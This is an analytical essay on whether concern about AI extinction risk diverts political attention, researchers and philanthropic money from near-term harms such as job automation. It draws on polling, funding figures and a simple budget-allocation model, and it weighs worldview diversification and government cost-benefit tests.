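In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change among the problems that mattered most. Existential risk and automation may therefore lose more attention to other subjects than to each other. Although 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, focus group members rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

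More recent polling shows no sign that concern about extinction has reduced concern about jobs. In August 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two years (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*).

### Politicians' time

In spring 2023, open letters and interviews brought the risk of human extinction from AI into the news. Late that year, Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp, made an early attempt to test the claim that this concern distracts from nearer-term harms. He looked at policy, search data, critics' Twitter followers, and grants, and compared the dispute with environmental politics.

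The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. Britain's AI Safety Summit fitted the distraction claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and mass automation.

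Grunewald built a simple causal model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, but with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely because one news story can mention both topics. Critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

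Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak and thought people would do better to debate how large the risks are. Some of his evidence is also out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its provisions on both bias and extreme risks.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of catastrophe are already creating political lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse. Suppose a government founds an AI agency whose legal task is to prevent disasters. It hires disaster experts, who then advise on the next law. An official who wants the agency to examine hiring software finds that the agency lacks the authority and staff to do so.

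Concern about one risk could plausibly draw attention and money from the other, but there is little evidence that it does. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure or the power of large companies. This is a criticism of the papers, and it cannot show what parliaments would have done without them.

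Bareis and colleagues give political examples of varying quality. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a researcher who shares that concern, later chaired a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both examples show influence. The paper also cites California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. It credits the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen has publicly dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone, and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

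California's record in 2025 offers some support to each side. The governor signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophes, and two weeks later he signed a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. That same day he vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He said the bill was too broad and did not suggest that the state had already done enough about AI.

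Mowshowitz thinks that in Washington, concern about near-term harms has hurt work on extinction risk more than the reverse. In his view, officials who dislike campaigns against biased algorithms have come to distrust anything called "safety", including work on extinction. He reports that many of them listen once somebody explains the difference. If he is right, there is some truth in the claim that near-term concerns draw support away from work on extinction, though the cause is a shared label rather than a shortage of time.

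### Researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, counting part-time work as fractions of a job. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. The total in 2022 was about 400. A reader objected that the estimate omits dozens of organisations, so the real number is probably higher.

No comparable count exists for automation. Labour economists, union officials and job-centre staff all deal with it, usually alongside other work. Robot safety is even harder to separate, because manufacturers pay for guards and sensors as part of the machine, and inspectors check robots on the same visit as ladders and forklifts. A few thousand safety researchers would still be few compared with the people in these professions, but nobody can give a reliable ratio.

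Fear of extinction has hardly crowded out other worries among AI researchers as a whole. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a preprint by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Three percent named existential risk. The title overstates this finding, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might still name misinformation as her main worry. But the result makes it unlikely that fear of extinction dominates the profession.

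### Money

Spending on AI safety is growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, who together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should exceed $1 billion in 2026.

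Donors have also pledged large sums to help workers. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) reports that a group founded in June by two former state governors has raised more than $735 million for apprenticeships, retraining and a stronger safety net. *Rockefeller Coalition Seeks $1 Billion to Help Americans Find Jobs* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another coalition with more than $800 million. The Rockefeller Foundation backs both groups, so the two totals may include some of the same money. The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $250 million to economic questions, according to *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba). *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) and *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (Axios, 2026) report further pledges by companies.

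| Purpose | Amount | What the figure leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 13 funders | About $570m in 2025, about $1.85bn expected in 2026 | Some grants count twice, several figures are estimates, and companies' and governments' own safety work is mostly missing |
| RAISE US | Over $735m | Spread over several years, with individual donations undisclosed |
| Rockefeller coalition | Over $800m | Possible overlap with RAISE US |
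| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | $250m at first | How quickly it will spend the money |
| Anthropic, research on economic effects | $200m at first | Few details at the time of the announcement |
| Training by Autodesk, Meta and Google | $350m, $115m and $50m | Much of it prepares people for skilled trades or data centres |

The worker pledges total about $2.5 billion, but that sum may count some money twice and covers several years, so it can't be compared with a single year of safety grants. If RAISE US spent its money over five years, it would have about $150 million a year. Philanthropy is also a small part of the support that workers receive. American unemployment insurance alone pays more than $30 billion in an ordinary year to people who have lost their jobs for any reason.

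A new fund could change how money is divided between the two concerns. Liu reports that Anthropic plans, if shareholders agree, to put 5 percent of its shares in a fund that may address job disruption. At a valuation of $500 billion, those shares would be worth $25 billion, more than 13 times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. But the fund may spend the money on other things, and nobody has said how much will go to workers.

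There is little sign that AI safety has taken money from efforts to help workers. In 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. An earlier version of Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) noted in July that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Few of the dollars, then, came from new donors who might otherwise have paid for retraining. AI safety is more likely to take money from the same donors' other causes, such as fighting malaria. Coefficient Giving says it is greatly increasing its spending on global health too, but the money it spends on safety researchers is still unavailable for bed nets.

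Both kinds of spending rose sharply in 2026, perhaps because the two worries reinforce each other, or because rapid progress in AI alarmed both sets of donors at once. Each cause might have received even more without the other.

Funding help for workers can serve technology companies' own interests, just as critics have long complained that talk of extinction does. Axios notes that companies such as Amazon spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up automation in their warehouses. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* questions how independent RAISE US can be when many of its backers profit from the spread of AI.

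Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, now limits what it can do. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 grant-making staff across all 13 funders, or roughly one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. Competition for skilled people may therefore matter more than competition for donations. For example, an economist who spends a year modelling how people might lose control of a machine economy has less time to study whether apprenticeships work.

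The OpenAI Foundation has to divide its money and attention between AI safety and economic questions. Manifund estimates that it will give $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026, the same amount as its first commitment to economic questions, though by 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of the safety grants. Siddarth and Zaremba, who announced the economic programme, are also two of the three people the Foundation has publicly named as working on AI resilience, so they have to split their time between the two.

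## How to divide limited effort between the two

A funder who cares about both problems has to decide how much money to give each. This depends mainly on how much more serious the later dangers are, and on how well work on present problems also guards against them. A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how these two factors interact.

### A budget of one

Suppose a foundation has a budget of 1 and spends a share a of it on near-term automation issues. The rest goes directly to work on later dangers. Transfer, t, is the fraction of each dollar spent on present problems that also counts against later dangers. It runs from 0, for work that teaches nothing useful later, to 1, for work that helps as much later as money given for that purpose. The total effort against later dangers is therefore

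(1 − a) + ta = 1 − (1 − t)a.

Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first. The model represents this with square roots, so four times the money does twice as much good. K is the weight of later dangers, or how many times as much good the same effort does there as on present problems. The total value is

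√a + K√(1 − (1 − t)a).

Moving a little more money to present problems raises the first term at a rate of 1/(2√a) and lowers the second at a rate of K(1 − t)/(2√(1 − (1 − t)a)). At the best split these rates are equal. Setting them equal and squaring gives

1 − (1 − t)a = K²(1 − t)²a,

so the best share for present problems is

a = 1/[(1 − t) + K²(1 − t)²],

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

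| K | Share at t = 0 | Share at t = 0.5 | Share at t = 0.9 | Everything goes to present problems above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | t = 0.38 |
| 3 | 10% | 36% | 100% | t = 0.72 |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 91% | t = 0.905 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% | t = 0.97 |

The model can justify Carrico's ordering in *The Politics of Progressive Technology Development* even for someone who gives later dangers three times the weight, as long as nearly three quarters of the present work carries over. At a weight of 30, about 97 percent has to carry over. For a large weight K, the required share is roughly 1 − 1/K, so a reader of Bostrom who sets K at a million would need all but about one millionth of the work to carry over. Work that doesn't carry over doesn't help with the later problem, and that loss matters more as K increases.

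Nobody has measured t, and it surely differs between a safety guard on a factory robot and research on why chatbots flatter people. A foundation can raise it by choosing its present projects carefully. MacAskill recommends working on "baby" versions of later problems, such as deciding what values today's AI systems should have. He also suggests that the rules governments will soon have to settle for asteroid mining could set precedents for dividing up resources beyond the solar system, though bad precedents could carry over too.

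The loss from a wrong split also depends on t. If K is 3 and t is 0.5, putting all effort into present problems loses only 6 percent of the achievable value, and putting none into them loses 10 percent. Without any transfer, putting all effort into present problems loses 68 percent. Following Carrico's advice therefore loses little of the achievable value if plenty carries over, but most of it if nothing does.

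### How fast the returns fall

The square root makes the algebra easy, but funders have used other curves. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky, who then led the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the same foundation used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and assumed logarithmic returns by default. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation for fields with many dissimilar problems, such as research.

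If nothing transfers, the best share for present problems under each curve is as follows.

| Returns | Good done by ten times the money | Share at K = 3 | Share at K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 4.2 times as much | 5% | 0.01% |
| Square root | 3.2 times | 10% | 0.1% |
| Karnofsky's guess | 2 times | 17% | 0.8% |
| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting point | 25% | 3% |

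Steeper diminishing returns make the split more even, but none of these curves rescues present problems at a weight of 30.

There is good reason to expect steep diminishing returns from work on catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with engineered diseases in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a disease infects more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and monitoring wastewater for new germs would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

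### Deadlines

The model leaves out timing because it divides a single budget at one moment, whereas Carrico's advice was about what to do first. A foundation can work on robots now and save money for superintelligence if the extreme dangers are decades away, but not if they may arrive in three years.

Lessons also take time to become useful. With K at 3 and t at 0.5, the best share of effort for present problems drops from 36 to 17 percent if there is an even chance that the later danger arrives before anyone can apply the lessons.

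Slow work on the far future may also come too late. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essays, concedes that research in some neglected areas may not produce benefits before superintelligence exists. It argues that such research can still be worth doing even if its value is discounted by 90 percent, but that holds only if the value was very large to begin with. Present problems have deadlines too. A cashier who loses her job owes rent at the end of the month, and help that arrives in three years may come after she has lost her home.

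### Help in the other direction

Work on later dangers can also help with present ones, as it did when researchers worried about superintelligence developed the training method behind today's chatbots. Let u be the fraction of money spent directly on later dangers that also counts toward present problems, and t the fraction that counts the other way. With K at 3 and t at 0, the best separate share for present problems falls from 10 percent to nothing as u rises from 0 to about 9 percent. This small overlap is enough because nearly all the money already goes to later dangers, and 9 percent of that is almost as much as present problems were getting before. If t is 0.5, u has to reach 25 percent.

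The value of u may well be that high for unreliable software, but it is close to zero for lost wages. A funder who treats "present problems" as one cause could therefore conclude that safety research addresses all of them, and provide no help for displaced workers.

The model also adds the two kinds of value together, as if neither affected the other. Forethought instead multiplies MacAskill's two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. If handling automation well leaves governments fairer and more competent, it raises Flourishing, which also makes preventing extinction more valuable.

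Forethought gives a further reason to lower K. In its invented example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. Because 95 percent of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, a person who prevents one has probably done so there. The future she saves is worth 1.9 percent of the best possible on average, about a fifth of the 10 percent she would have assumed by averaging the two worlds equally. A planner who had set K at 15 would have to cut it to about 3, which would raise the best share for present problems without transfer from 0.4 to 10 percent. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation between risk and the value of the future could run the other way.

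### Not knowing K or t

Uncertainty about K does not by itself justify a moderate split, because only the average of K matters in this model. If K is 3 with 99 percent probability and 1,000 with 1 percent probability, the average is about 13, and the best share without transfer falls from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. A slim chance of enormous stakes then determines nearly the whole budget. This is the problem of fanaticism again, and a planner who finds the result absurd has to reject either the 1,000 or the rule of maximising expected value.

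Uncertainty about t changes the split much less. With K at 3, a planner who thinks t is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9 should give 27 percent to present problems, compared with 31 percent if she knew it was 0.45. It may be worth paying a few historians and engineers to find out whether t is closer to 0 or 0.9 before committing the rest of the money.

### The next dollar

The simplest rule that real funders use instead of this model is to spend each dollar where it will do the most good. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied this rule to global health. She imagines a grantmaker choosing between African children at risk of malaria and American children with cancer. A year's preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child, so the grantmaker funds malaria work until another dollar there would save no more lives than a dollar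 spent on cancer. The grantmaker would fund cancer work only after that point, which no existing philanthropy has enough money to reach.

To compare health with income, Open Philanthropy measured benefits in units equal to giving one dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Raising one person's income by a fraction z for a year counts as

50,000 × ln(1 + z)

units, whatever the person earned before. Open Philanthropy set the bar for global health and wellbeing grants at slightly over 2,000 units per dollar. Consider a retraining course that raises a displaced American worker's income by 10 percent for five years. It is worth about 23,800 units, so to clear a bar of 2,000 it could cost no more than $12 per worker.

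No real course is that cheap. A $1 million campaign that persuaded a government to provide the course to 84,000 workers would reach the bar, ignoring the government's own spending. But even without considering superintelligence, malaria medicine is a better use of money than direct help for workers in rich countries. The comment on Carrico's blog favored Botswana over San Francisco in the same way.

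Oehlsen explicitly leaves global catastrophic risks out of this method. To include them, a foundation would need an agreed value of K, and reasonable people's estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude.

### A budget for each worldview

Coefficient Giving deals with this by splitting its money among "worldviews", which are sets of debatable beliefs about what matters and how change happens. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, centred on measurable gains in health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals as well as people. Displaced workers fit best under health and wellbeing, where they face the $12 problem.

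Karnofsky's argument for splitting relies partly on diminishing returns. Suppose a foundation has ten units of money and ten worldviews to choose from, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If ten times the money does twice as much good, putting everything into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10, while giving one unit to each achieves 5 + 9 = 14. But with only two worldviews and two units of money, putting both units into the better one achieves 6.2, while an even split achieves 6. Diminishing returns give a funder who is unsure whether to prioritize near-term robots or existential risk some reason to support both, but not to support them equally. Karnofsky also accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the rest.

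He offers a different argument for people whose values conflict. If they negotiated before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the money would support everyone's cause up to the point where returns fall steeply. By his figures, the rich person's favourite cause would lose half its results, but everyone else would gain a great deal. Carrico and Anissimov could have made a bargain like this in 2007, when neither ran a foundation.

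Coefficient Giving now puts most weight on the claim that some values have no common scale, so no calculation could show one worldview to be better. In the model, this would mean K has no correct value. The claim is plausible when comparing chickens with people. It is less convincing when comparing jobs with extinction, because much of the disagreement there is about how likely a catastrophe is and whether money can make it less likely, and evidence can change people's minds about both.

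Fixed budgets can also waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that they imply inconsistent values from one year to the next. Suppose an extra dollar buys one unit of safety in either year, but one unit of help for workers this year and four next year. A foundation could move a dollar from workers to safety this year and move one back next year. Safety would end up unchanged and workers would gain three units, for the same total spending. Even someone who thinks that safety and help for workers can't be measured on a common scale should welcome this trade. Sempere wants foundations to estimate relative values and equalise the returns on the last dollar across causes and years. He admits that he knows little about how Open Philanthropy works internally, and that its scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises.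 The trade also requires a good estimate of what a dollar will buy next year.

In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis similarly objects to dividing money among causes before comparing particular projects. A promising cause can contain excellent projects, useless ones and some that do harm. A foundation that allots 30 percent to automation before looking at projects may end up funding a poor retraining scheme while an excellent safety project goes unfunded, or the reverse.

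### What governments owe their citizens

Unlike a foundation with a fixed budget, a government can tax or borrow to pay for anything that is worth more than it costs, so it can fund both retraining and pandemic defences if both pass that test.

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would make a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for a decade. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The calculation excludes benefits to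 foreigners and does not rely on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which rests on the authors' judgement. All else equal, the package fails the test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. The AI part is much easier to defend because they allow at most $10 billion for it, which would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 65,000. But when they wrote, the world spent less than $100 million a year on the problem. Private funders alone now expect to spend many times that, so some of the cheapest gains may already have been made.

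Shulman and Thornley warn democratic governments against adopting Bostrom's reasoning about distant generations. A government that adopted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government. If citizens come to care more about distant generations, a government can spend what they are willing to pay. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild.

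Unemployed workers also have a claim on their own government that they don't have on a foundation. A ministry can't refuse them benefits that the law promises by arguing that the money would do more good if spent on research.

### What a foundation or one person can do

A foundation has no such obligation and can leave unemployment benefit to the state. It can also back long shots, because it will not go bankrupt if they fail, as an investor might. But a very large foundation soon uses up the best opportunities in any field, so it has good reason to spread its money across fields.

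Neither Coefficient Giving nor Karnofsky gives the same advice to small donors. Karnofsky thinks diversifying makes no sense for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. American unemployment insurance is roughly 16 times the grants that the main AI safety funders expect to make in 2026, though much of that insurance has nothing to do with automation. If that is the ratio of spending on present problems to spending on later dangers, then with square-root returns and no transfer, a small donor's next dollar does more good on present problems only if K is below a quarter. If half of the present spending also helped against later dangers, the threshold would rise to 1.5, because later dangers would already be getting much more support. But unemployment insurance probably does very little to reduce later dangers.

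These figures are averages, and she can choose a specific option that does better. A legal clinic for injured warehouse workers that will close next month without another $20,000 might be the best one she can find.

Moving people between causes is harder than moving money. MacAskill writes that personal fit, meaning how good someone would be at each kind of work, will often decide career choices. Suppose an average year of work on later dangers does three times as much good as an average year on present problems. A labour economist is twice as good as average at studying layoffs but would be only 30 percent as good at technical AI safety. She does 2 units of good in her own field and would do 0.9 in the other, so she should stay. If work on later dangers is worth 30 times as much, the figures are 2 and 9, and she should apparently retrain, unless supervising her would take up too much of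 a better researcher's time. She could also stay in labour economics and study how workers might keep some bargaining power once employers no longer need them.
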